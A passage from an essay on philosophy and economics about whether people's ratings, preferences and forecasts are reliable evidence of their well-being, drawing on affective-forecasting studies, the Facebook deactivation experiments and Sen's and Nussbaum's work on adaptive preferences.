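As the arsenic example showed, the link breaks if a person has false beliefs or is acting for someone else's good. It also breaks if she judges her own good badly. A patient might give a course of physiotherapy one star because the exercises hurt and she takes the pain to mean they are damaging her knee.

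When the conditions hold, her rating depends on whether the course helped her. If it hadn't helped, she would have noticed and given it a lower score. For any high rating to be evidence of a good, people who have that good must be more likely to give a high rating than people who lack it.

Suppose that 80% of people with a loyal friend give the friendship at least four stars, and so do 40% of people whose "friend" is only after their money. A high rating is then twice as likely if the friend is loyal, so it doubles the odds of loyalty. If the odds were even before the rating, they are now two to one, which is a probability of about 67%. But the deceived wife rates her marriage just as highly as she would if her husband were faithful, so her rating is no evidence that he is.

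How often people meet the conditions is a question of fact. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, accepts that preferences might be good but fallible evidence, but objects that Hausman and McPherson haven't shown that they are. They would have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough to use, or that they are in some other sense the best evidence we have. These claims differ because the best evidence we have can still be too unreliable to use. Psychologists have tested how well people predict what will make them happy, and some of their results are discouraging.

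Hersch raises a more basic difficulty. To find out whether people are good judges of their own well-being, we would have to compare their judgments with their actual well-being, which seems to require a theory of well-being. Hausman wanted to do without one, because philosophers don't agree on a theory and economists can't wait until they do.

Hausman's solution is to rely on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. People accept these whattheir philosophical views, so we can use them to identify bad judges of well-being. In experiments from the 1980s, people reported being much happier with their lives as a whole after finding a dime on a copy machine. We can tell without a theory of well-being that a dime barely improves a life, so something was wrong with those reports.

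Hersch suggests a charitable reason to ask people what they prefer even though we already have the platitudes. Platitudes cover the easy cases, but economists need preferences for the hard ones, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, or whether the law should require people to have health insurance. If people choose sensibly in cases where we can check, we might trust them in similar cases where we can't.

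Even if that step is sound, it doesn't favour preferences over other measures of well-being. It is also a platitude that people usually have a fair idea of how their lives are going, which supports using reports of life satisfaction, and we could defend some objective measures in the same way. Hersch worries about what to do when these measures disagree. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin argued that rising national income increases reported happiness much less than comparisons between rich and poor people within a country would suggest. Other economists dispute this, but if he is right, a government that relies on income will favour different policies from one that relies on satisfaction, and we can't use platitudes to determine which government is doing more for its people.

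People built useful thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat, by marking where the liquid stood in freezing water and in boiling water. Platitudes about well-being can serve as similar fixed points, so preferences may be useful evidence even without a theory. But a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at both fixed points can give different readings in between, and the fixed points can't show which one is right.

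The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius propose instead that governments rely on people's values about their own welfare, which are more stable than passing preferences. They admit that people can be wrong about their own good, but doubt that people tend to be radically wrong. Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, asks how they could know this. To say that people are mostly right, we need a standard other than what people say.

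For policy purposes, Hersch proposes a compromise that takes one core commitment from each family of theories. Under it, something counts towards a person's well-being only if she experiences it, she endorses it and it is real. Hersch compares this to three friends choosing a sport to watch on television, who settle on volleyball because one wants a ball, one wants no physical contact and one wants teams.

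The compromise would give ratings a clear use, because a rating can show whether a person endorses an experience, and a researcher can check separately whether the experience is what that person believes it to be. The deceived wife, for example, endorses a faithful marriage that she doesn't have. However, objective-list theorists would give up more than the others by accepting the compromise, because they alone hold that something can be good for a person who doesn't endorse it. If only endorsed experiences count, the friendship that the woman rated one star doesn't benefit her.

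Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, makes a more modest recommendation, a "cautious use of preferences as indicators of well-being". Hausman accepts that, after the findings of behavioural economics, economists can't simply defer to people's preferences. Some economists respond by looking for the "true" preferences behind the ones people show. The economist Robert Sugden would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people than by welfare, a proposal Hausman rejects.

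This partly answers Sarch, since a cautious economist only has to claim that preferences are reliable in the case at hand, not in general. It answers Hersch less well, because an economist can be equally cautious about preferences and life satisfaction and still find that the two support different policies.

Objective-list theorists are better placed to answer this question than economists who want to stay neutral about what well-being is, because they can check ratings against their list. If friendship and knowledge are on it, a researcher can find out by other means who has friends and who has learned something, and then see whether those people give higher ratings. A desire theorist won't accept the result as a test of whether people are right about their own good. But it would show whether ratings are evidence of friendship and knowledge, which is what the objective-list theorist wants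 to know.

### What do people have in mind when they judge a life?

A rating might also fail to reflect objective goods because the rater wasn't thinking about them. If people judge a life only by how pleasant it is, a high rating is evidence of pleasure and only indirectly, if at all, of anything else.

In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues investigated what ordinary people count as a good life. In their first experiment, 1,253 people recruited online each read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player. Between stories, the researchers varied how happy Richard was, whether he had the career he wanted, or how much he achieved, while trying to hold the other two factors steady. Everyone then answered "How well did Richard's life go for him?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the average answers.

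| What varied | Low | Neutral | High | Difference between low and high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 | 2.8 |
| Achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 | 1.3 |
| Getting what he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 | 1.0 |

All three factors made a difference, and happiness made the largest. Readers thought a sad Richard was much worse off than one who was neither happy nor sad, but they saw a smaller difference between the neutral Richard and a very happy one.

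The achievement stories matter most for objective goods. In them, Richard "doesn't care about achievement or recognition" and has a very happy life doing exactly what he wants. Readers still thought his life went better for him when he became world-famous than when hardly anyone knew his work. They seem to have believed that achievement was good for him even though he didn't care about it, which is what an objective-list theorist would say.

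This evidence is imperfect, because readers may have imagined differences between the stories besides Richard's achievement. In the low-achievement version, Richard the painter has to support himself by other means, so readers may have pictured him spending his days at a job he liked less. They may also have doubted that a failed painter was as happy as a celebrated one, although Bronsteen and colleagues anticipated this and repeated in the stories that Richard was happy.

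The bottom row of the table is hard for desire theorists to explain. In the low version, Richard never wanted to be a painter and had wanted to be a professional athlete. In the neutral version, he had no real desire to be a painter or anything else. A theory that subtracts unfulfilled desires from fulfilled ones implies that the would-be athlete is worse off, other things being equal, but readers rated the two lives about the same.

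In a second experiment, with 1,128 people, the researchers set happiness against each of the other factors. In one story, Jenny is happy teaching ballet in a small town but has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she has achieved that dream and is miserable. Similar stories set happiness against achievement, and others featured a doctor and a business owner. Happy characters who hadn't got what they wanted scored 5.57 on average, and those who hadn't achieved much scored 5.02. Unhappy characters who had achieved a lot scored 3.89, and those who had what they wanted scored 3.71.

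Bronsteen and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons aren't decisive, because nobody can be sure that Jenny is as happy in one story as she is successful in another. They put more weight on a statistical analysis of how happy, successful and satisfied each reader thought the person was. In the stories that set happiness against achievement, readers' judgments of the person's happiness predicted their verdicts on her life more than twice as strongly as their judgments of her success did (0.57 against 0.20 on a standardised scale).

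Jenny's stories differ in friendship as well as happiness. The happy Jenny goes bowling with her friends at weekends, while the unhappy one goes to exclusive parties and feels pressure to impress her celebrity acquaintances. A reader who thinks friendship is an objective good therefore has a reason to prefer the small-town life, regardless of how Jenny feels. The experiments also measured objective goods mainly by professional success and fame, which few philosophers list in that form. Readers might have given more weight to friendship or knowledge.

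Earlier experiments by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron, which Bronsteen and colleagues describe, dealt more closely with friendship. Participants read about a man who feels cheerful and satisfied only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. His cheerfulness dominated their assessments, but the deception mattered more when they were asked whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" than when they were asked whether he was "happy". So a researcher who wants people to take objective goods into account shouldn't ask them how happy they are.

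Philosophers seem to judge well-being differently from other people. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 53% of philosophers accepted an objective-list theory, 19% a desire theory and 13% hedonism. Philosophers may have thought harder about the question, or people who like objective lists may be more likely to become philosophers.

Together, the experiments suggest that ordinary people have objective goods in mind but give them less weight than happiness. The participants also had an advantage over people rating their own lives, because they had read whether Richard was successful or whether the man's friends despised him. The man himself would have rated his life without knowing what his friends thought of him.

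A rating can be evidence of a good that the rater isn't thinking about. Suppose a woman scores each evening with her friend purely by how much she enjoyed it. People generally enjoy evenings with someone they are fond of, so her scores will tend to be higher if the friendship is real, even if she never considers whether it is. Ratings of enjoyment will be less helpful for goods that are tedious or painful to acquire, such as knowledge of irregular verbs.

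### What averaging removes

So far the rater has been one person, but researchers usually collect many ratings and average them. A simple model shows what they gain. For each rater:

rating = benefit + shared error + individual noise

The benefit is how good the thing really is for people like the rater. Shared error pushes everyone's rating in the same direction. Individual noise is whatever pushes one person's rating up and another's down, and it averages out to zero in the long run. (The model assumes that we can put benefit on the same scale as the ratings, and that everyone benefits equally. If they don't, the average estimates the average benefit, which may not be right for anyone in particular.)

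The dime on the copy machine is noise, at least in a large survey. A few respondents will have found some money that morning and a few will have lost some, so the effects will roughly cancel. In another experiment from the same period, Germans were happier with their lives as a whole after watching their national team win a championship game than after watching it lose. If a researcher surveyed the whole country on the night of a win, the effect would be a shared error and would not cancel.

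Suppose that an accurate rating of German lives would be 6 out of 10, that the win adds half a point to nearly everyone's answer, and that individual noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, so that most people's answers fall within 2 points of the average. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters:

noise in the average = noise in one rating ÷ √(number of raters)

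The typical random error in the average falls from 2 points with one person to 0.2 with 100 people and 0.02 with 10,000. The average gets closer to 6.5, so a researcher who asks 10,000 people will report a very precise figure that is half a point too high.

Close agreement between raters therefore shows only that there is little noise in their ratings. Raters can all make the same mistake, as the children in Plato's *Gorgias* might have done by agreeing unanimously that the pastry cook was a better man than the doctor.

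Comparing ratings removes an error only if the error affects both options equally. If the researcher surveys people in two cities on the night of the match, the win raises both averages by the same amount, so the difference between them is still accurate. But the children's liking for sweets raises the cook's rating and not the doctor's, so comparing the two men leaves the error in place. Someone who then picks whatever has the highest ratings will tend to pick things that the error favours.

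Votes behave in a similar way. Mill held that if competent judges disagree, we must accept the verdict of the majority as final. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, had worked out in 1785 when a majority deserves this kind of trust. Suppose 101 raters each say which of two options is better for people, each has a probability p of being right, and each judges independently of the rest. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is:

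P(majority is right) = the sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of 101. The majority is right about 98% of the time if each rater is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
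|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The majority of a large group can thus be very reliable even when each rater is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, which is a strong reason to ask many people. But if each rater is slightly less accurate than a coin toss, the majority will usually be wrong, and adding more raters makes it wrong more often.

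The calculation also depends on the raters being independent. Suppose 80% of questions are ordinary ones, which each rater gets right 70% of the time. The other 20% are trick questions that mislead most raters, and each rater gets these right only 20% of the time. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6). But a majority of 101 raters will now get almost all of the ordinary questions right and almost all of the trick questions wrong, so it will be right about 80% of the time instead of 98%, and adding more raters won't help.

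Mill's judges may have this kind of problem. People who can appreciate both Greek poetry and a music hall have usually spent years learning Greek, and they would not want to think those years were wasted. Using only experienced judges removes mistakes due to ignorance, but it may add a bias that those judges share.

A researcher can't tell from the votes alone whether her raters are more often right or wrong. If 101 raters are each right 60% of the time, about 61 of them will typically vote for the better option, and if they are each right 40% of the time, about 61 will typically vote for the worse one. The split is about 61 to 40 in both cases, so to tell them apart she needs to know the right answer to some of the questions from another source.

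## How well do people predict what will make them happy?

Psychologists call people's predictions of how happy something will make them affective forecasts. Researchers can check these forecasts by asking people again later. The forecasts matter for ratings because people choose or favour many things, such as a job or a move to another city, before experiencing them.

Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, divide a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how intense it will be and how long it will last. People are very accurate about the first part, according to *Affective forecasting*, a report by the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to increase happiness. For example, almost everyone expects a holiday to be pleasant and an operation to be unpleasant. People make more mistakes about intensity and duration.

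People tend to expect feelings to last longer than they do. One reason is focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one is attending to. A man who imagines life a year after losing his job thinks about the job, and not about his daughter's football matches or repainting the kitchen. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier study of college football fans, who overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness. Fans who first considered what else they would be doing in the days after the game made better predictions, but still overestimated the effect.

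### Break-ups, tenure and an election

The best-known evidence comes from *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998), which compared predicted with reported happiness in three real settings. Participants rated their general happiness from 1 to 7.

In the first study, students who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one. The researchers compared their answers with those of students who had been through one in the previous two months. Students without a partner also predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship.

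In the second study, 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted how happy they would be in each of the ten years after getting or being denied tenure (a permanent post). The researchers compared these predictions with reports from 67 people who had already been through the tenure decision, 20 of whom had been denied.

In the third study, voters leaving a polling station in 1994 predicted how happy they would be a month after their candidate for governor of Texas won or lost. The researchers reached 25 of them by telephone a month later.

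| Situation | Average prediction | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Two months after a break-up | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Six months into a relationship | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| First five years after failing to get tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| First five years after getting tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| A month after one's candidate lost | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| A month after one's candidate won | 4.90 | 4.40 |

People greatly overestimated how unhappy all three bad events would make them. They were more accurate about the good events, although tenure made professors less happy in the first five years than their junior colleagues expected. The gap for the winning voters was too small to distinguish from chance. For the sixth to tenth years after the tenure decision, the junior professors' predictions were about right for both getting tenure and being denied it.

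The 4.71 in the table for the tenure study is the average of only seven people. Also, in the first two studies, the people who predicted their feelings were different from the people who reported them. Perhaps the professors who would have been most miserable without tenure worked hardest and got it, so the ones who reported on being denied it were calmer people. The election study avoids this problem because the same voters made the predictions and the reports, and they couldn't individually affect the result.

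Gilbert and colleagues think people's predictions are too gloomy partly because people overlook how good they are at explaining bad news away. Voters on the losing side of an election thought better of the winner, George W. Bush, a month afterward than they had before it, though he hadn't yet taken office and they hadn't expected to change their minds. In another of their studies, students received or imagined receiving an unflattering verdict on their personalities from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. A computer's verdict is easier to dismiss, but the students who only imagined it did not take this into account.

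### Did the wording of the question cause the error?

Levine and colleagues suspected that people predict their feelings better than these studies implied. Researchers typically ask someone to imagine an event, such as an election defeat, and then to predict how happy she will be "in general". Having just imagined the defeat, she may think they are asking how she will feel about it. Later they ask how happy she is in general without mentioning the election, so her prediction and her report may be about different things.

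To test this, they asked 394 students three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3 on a scale from 1 to 9. After Obama won, the McCain supporters who reported their general happiness were far happier than they had predicted, but those who reported how happy they felt about the result were about as unhappy as they had predicted. Among supporters of both candidates, the correlation between predictions and later reports was 0.89 for feelings about the result and only 0.30 for general happiness.

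In a separate group, 75% of the students who answered the "in general" question said they took it to mean how they would feel when the result came to mind.

Levine and colleagues then tried to make the question clearer. Students who went on to get a lower exam grade than they expected had predicted an average general happiness of 4.42 out of 9 but later reported 6.36. Other students first answered separate questions about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Their predictions of general happiness averaged 5.40 and their reports 6.03, so the error was about a third as large.

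Levine and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined 84 studies. People overestimated how strongly they would feel by about 0.8 standard deviations when researchers asked about their general feelings some time after the event. When the question mentioned the event, the overestimate was about 0.4 standard deviations after a delay and close to zero immediately after the event.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that Levine and colleagues had left out studies that contradicted them, misclassified others, and included experiments designed to reduce the error. After correcting these problems, they found that people overestimated their feelings about the event itself by about half a standard deviation, both immediately and after a delay.

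Levine, Lench and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded selected studies without applying one rule to all of them. They also ran a new experiment on timing. People who read only a summary of an article about a child's death rated how bad they expected to feel after reading the whole article at 4.92 out of 9. Others read the article and reported 4.33 straight away, 3.41 after two questions about how well written and absorbing it was, and 2.93 after a two-minute neutral video. If two minutes make this much difference, the accuracy of a forecast depends heavily on when researchers check it.

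Neither side denies that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness. Levine and colleagues showed that the usual question exaggerates this error, but clearer questions didn't remove it. Which forecast matters depends on the decision. Someone buying a concert ticket needs to know how she will feel during the concert, which she can probably predict fairly well, but someone choosing a career needs to know how she will feel on an ordinary day, when she isn't thinking about the choice.

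### Five years after a life event

A long-running German survey avoids the problem of wording because its questions didn't mention any particular event. Between 1991 and 2004, it asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10, and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) compares the predictions people made in their first interview after a major event with how satisfied they were five years later.

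The table gives the average change from people's own earlier level of satisfaction, which keeps lifelong optimists and pessimists from distorting the comparison. A negative error means that people were too pessimistic. (Some errors differ slightly from the other columns because of rounding.)

| Event | Change soon after | Change expected in five years | Actual change after five years | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
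| Death of a spouse | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Unemployment after a plant closure | −1.08 | −0.63 | −0.14 | −0.49 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

Widowed people made the largest error. They expected to recover partly, but on average they returned to their old level of satisfaction. Odermatt and Stutzer calculate how much of the adjustment people failed to foresee:

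share not foreseen = (expected change − actual change) ÷ (change soon after − actual change)

For widowed people this is (−0.62 − 0.02) ÷ (−1.24 − 0.02), or about a half. For unemployment it is about a third.

People who lost their jobs because a whole plant closed made an even larger error in their predictions. Cheerful employees lose their jobs in a closure too, so the error probably doesn't arise just because gloomy people are more likely both to lose their jobs and to make gloomy predictions.

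The other results are weaker. The errors for disability and marriage are only borderline significant, and the error for marriage shrank to about a third of its size when Odermatt and Stutzer included only people with both a prediction and an outcome. They found no reliable error for separation or divorce. People who had just separated were much less satisfied than usual, but on average they correctly predicted that they would be back to normal in five years.

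Many widowed people seem to have underestimated how far they would adjust to living alone. Unexpected new partners don't seem to fully explain their pessimism, because those who stayed widowed made errors of a similar size. Some may also have felt awkward telling an interviewer, soon after a funeral, that they expected to be fine. The comparison also assumes that people use the 0-to-10 scale in the same way throughout, which is less certain when they have adjusted to lasting hardship.

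These people had already lost a spouse or a job when they made their predictions, so they knew far more about the loss than someone imagining it, but they still misjudged what would follow. A hindsight rating given a few months after an event can therefore be a poor guide to its effects over several years.

### Choosing something other than happiness

People who correctly predict what will make them happier may still choose something else. Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 2,699 people about hypothetical choices, such as one between more sleep and more money. The participants were patients in a Denver waiting room, a national sample of American adults, and Cornell students. In 83% of cases on average, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier.

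The exceptions mostly went in one direction. Among the Cornell students who expected the choice between sleep and money to affect their happiness, 23% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would choose the money, and only 1% the reverse. Between following a passion and taking a more practical career path, 35% expected to be happier following their passion but would choose the practical career, and 3% the reverse. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, more people would choose the money than expected it to make them happier. As a check, Benjamin and colleagues also offered an apple or an orange, a choice in which little but enjoyment was at stake. Only 5% of the students who expected a difference chose the fruit they thought would make them less happy.

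The students also predicted how each option would affect eleven other aspects of their lives. Their own expected happiness was by far the best predictor of which option they would choose. A one-point increase in expected happiness was associated with a 0.46-point increase in how strongly they favoured an option, compared with 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over their lives and their family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

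If the students' predictions were right, a hedonist would have to say that many of those who picked the practical career chose badly for themselves. An objective-list theorist could defend some of them, because a sense of purpose may come with real achievement, but that defence doesn't extend easily to students who wanted status. The choices were also hypothetical, so we don't know how many of these students would turn down a real offer to follow their passion.

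### Misleading memories

People could learn from experience to make better forecasts, but only if they remember the experience accurately. In 1996 the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published a study of patients undergoing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that was often painful at the time. The patients rated their pain every minute during the procedure and judged their overall pain afterwards. Their later judgments depended mainly on how bad the pain was at its worst and in the last few minutes. The length of the procedure made almost no difference, although it ranged from a few minutes to more than an hour.

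Suppose one patient has a ten-minute procedure in which the pain reaches 8 out of 10 and is still at 7 when it ends. Another has a twenty-five-minute procedure in which the pain also reaches 8 but fades to 1 by the end. If each patient remembers the average of the peak and final pain, the first remembers a 7.5 and the second a 4.5, even though the second may well have suffered more in total.

Redelmeier, Kahneman and Joel Katz later tested this in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients had the same procedure as the others plus some extra discomfort, yet they rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 against 4.9. They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy in the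 following years.

If well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, the longer colonoscopy was worse for patients that day, even though they rated it better. Still, returning for another may have been good for their health, since colonoscopies can prevent cancer. So a mistaken memory of pain may have led some of them to a good decision.

The patients may not all have been mistaken, either. Levine and colleagues point to evidence that people ignore duration partly because they think researchers are asking how bad an experience was on average, not how bad it was in total. As with forecasts, we have to know which question a person was answering before we call the rating wrong. This misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the colonoscopy ratings, though, because an average would give the last few minutes no special weight.

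### Wanting without liking

People can also want something strongly without enjoying it much. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found evidence for this in rats, which lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of some rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if no one had fed them, but they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. In a later experiment, mice with unusually high levels of dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly than other mice, without seeming to like it more.

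Berridge concluded that the brain produces wanting and liking in partly separate ways. Drugs and the cues people associate with them can increase wanting while liking stays the same or declines. Something similar may happen in people with Parkinson's disease who start gambling compulsively while taking medicines that imitate dopamine.

This gives a biological reason to think that a man who returns to a slot machine every evening may not be enjoying himself. It also makes frequent use a doubtful sign that people benefit from things they use out of habit, such as social media and AI companions. But rats' faces are indirect evidence of what rats feel, and most human wanting isn't compulsive. People generally like what they want, so we need evidence about a particular product before we treat it as an exception.

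### Four weeks without Facebook

In the autumn of 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. An economist who relies on revealed preferences would conclude that four weeks of Facebook was worth about that much to a typical participant.

About 60% of the participants were willing to stop for less than $102. The researchers paid a random selection of this group to stop and compared them with the rest of the group, who carried on as usual. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, which they spent partly watching television alone and partly with friends and family. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

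After giving up Facebook for four weeks, participants used it about a fifth less than the comparison group. They also asked for up to 14% less money to give it up again. So some of them seem to have overestimated how much they would miss it, or to have been using it partly out of habit.

Later experiments support the main result, though the effects are small. Before the 2020 US election, in an experiment with more than 35,000 people, Allcott and a larger team paid some Facebook and Instagram users to stay off one platform for six weeks and others for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues had people leave Facebook for a week in 2019 and found suggestive evidence that their well-being improved.

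People in these experiments knew whether they had left the platform, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The 2018 experiment also left out the people who wanted the most money to leave, who may benefit most from Facebook. And a person can ask for $100 to leave Facebook without believing that it makes her happier. She may want to keep up with a cousin abroad, or to know what is going on in the world.

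Those who deactivated in 2018 did know less about the news afterwards, by about 0.19 standard deviations, and the Bosnian users also lost some knowledge of current events. If knowledge and friendship are both objective goods, the American participants lost some knowledge but may have gained in friendship, since they spent more time with friends. We can't tell from their improved mood whether they were better off overall.

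Studies of affective forecasting count a prediction as wrong if it differs from how happy people later say they are. An assistant professor who dreads losing her job may overestimate how unhappy she would be and still be right that she would lose something valuable, such as the chance to finish twenty years of research. To find out whether people judge that kind of loss correctly, researchers would have to measure what happened to her research as well as her mood.

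## Do people who are used to hardship rate their lives too highly?

Widowed people in the German survey returned, on average, to their old level of satisfaction within five years, which we would naturally call a recovery. When a woman who has been poor, overworked and ill for most of her life says she is satisfied with it, her answer is harder to interpret. She may have found real sources of happiness, or she may have learned not to want what she can't have.

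The political theorist Jon Elster described the second possibility in *Sour Grapes* (1983), using Aesop's fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If someone gives the grapes to a crow, the fox loses nothing by his own preferences, because he doesn't want sour grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for giving them to the crow. An adaptive preference, like the fox's, is a preference or rating that a person has adjusted to fit limited options.

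Some changes of taste come from experience and are not adaptive in Elster's sense. A man who moves to the country and stops missing the city after a few years has learned something about both, and he would probably still prefer the country if he could afford to move back. The fox who decides the grapes are sour because he can't reach them should want them again once he can.

The fox is also an easy case, because he is mistaken about the grapes and one bite would correct him. A person who knows the grapes are sweet but no longer cares is a harder case.

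### Contentment and deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen thinks the harder case is common among very deprived people. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen can't believe that this person is doing well just because he is satisfied. People with little hope limit their desires to what they can get, which spares them disappointment. They may then get most of what they want, but Sen denies that this is the same kind of success as that of confident, well-placed people who get what they want.

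The simple desire theory illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a woman wants to go to school with a strength of 8 and wants to drink tea with her neighbours with a strength of 3. She gets the tea but not the schooling, so her welfare is 3 − 8 = −5. If she stops wanting to go to school, her welfare rises to 3, so the theory implies that giving up this desire did her more good than the tea did.

For Sen, happiness is one of the things that make a life go well, and a desire can be evidence of what a person values. The main trouble comes when we use happiness and desire to compare people. A landowner's son who fails to get into university may rate his life lower than a labourer's daughter who never imagined going rates hers.

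A rating can also go wrong because the question means something different to the person answering it. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, discusses the observation that a typical woman in rural India, asked about her own welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. Sen rejects some scholars' conclusion that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such societies. He argues that an undernourished woman is badly off whether or not she has an opinion on the matter, and that inequality within families often lasts because those who lose by it accept it as legitimate. India had 97.2 women for every 100 men in 1901 and 93.5 in 1981. With the average African ratio, it would have had about 30 million more women. A satisfaction survey could hardly have revealed this shortfall, because the women who had died of neglect couldn't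 answer it.

Sen also points to evidence that women's sense of what they are owed depends on their circumstances. Zarina Bhatty studied women in Allahabad who made cheap cigarettes for wages, and found that most said their families treated them better because they earned money. Many thought women should have their own income. Maria Mies studied women in Narsapur who made lace at home for the world market. They saw it as a spare-time activity rather than real work, and so could not bargain for a fair wage. Women who already wanted independence may have been more likely to look for paid work, so the job may not explain the whole difference.

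The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some of the preferences people have are a bad basis for social policy. She starts instead from a list of central capabilities, which are things people should be able to do or be. One of her examples is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti seems to have thought at the time that abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. Vasanti later left, and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

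Vasanti never came to like the abuse, so she would presumably have answered truthfully if someone had asked whether it hurt. But she lacked the idea that she had a right to anything better. Her answer would have been less reliable if someone had asked how satisfied she was with her marriage, because she might have compared her husband with what she thought wives could expect.

### The widows of Singur

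Sen's best-known evidence comes from a 1944 health survey around Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the great Bengal famine. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out the survey, and Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. According to Nussbaum's account, quoted in course notes from Pomona College, 45.6% of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows, all of whom answered "ill". Yet widows in India tended to be especially deprived of food and health care.

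On these figures, widowers complained about eighteen times as often as widows. Some of the gap could reflect a real difference in health. In many countries men's risk of dying rises more than women's after a spouse dies, and a widower in a Bengali village may have lost the person who cooked for him and nursed him. But it is hard to believe that widowers were eighteen times as likely to be unwell.

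That doesn't explain why the widows complained so little. They may have thought of constant tiredness as normal. They may also have known they were ill but been reluctant to say so to an official, or in front of the relatives they depended on. In the Pomona notes, a participant suggests that the women may have had other priorities. The complete absence of "indifferent" answers is also odd, and may reflect how the interviewers put the question. The survey is good evidence that the widows' answers were a poor guide to their health, but much weaker evidence that they had adapted to being ill.

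In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) found that Indians with no education reported more ill health than those with the most education. They used three large national surveys from between 1995 and 2004, and the result held on all four of their measures: any reported illness, sickness in the last 15 days, sickness in the last year, and a poor rating of one's own health. If deprived people generally failed to notice or report illness, the poorest Indians should have looked misleadingly healthy in these surveys. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that researchers have been too dismissive of what people say about their health.

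This is strong evidence against the idea that deprivation stops people from complaining altogether, but a weaker version of Sen's claim could still be true. Suppose that 40% of uneducated people and 20% of highly educated people are ill, and that the uneducated report only three-quarters of their illnesses while the educated report all of theirs. Surveys would then show illness rates of 30% and 20%. Uneducated people would still appear less healthy, but the gap would be half its real size.

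In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's reports of illness with medical tests on the same people. The reports substantially understated how common high blood pressure and lung disease were. But high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so people who don't report it may never have seen a doctor and may be unaware of it rather than resigned to it.

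Sen made a similar point by comparing the Indian states of Kerala and Bihar. People in Kerala reported worse health than people in Bihar, although they lived much longer. They also had more schooling and better access to doctors, so they were more likely to know what was wrong with them. In *Health: perception versus observation*, Sen accepts that patients are the authority on sensations such as pain, but argues that statistics based on their reports can badly mislead health policy.

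### Ratings by disabled people and patients

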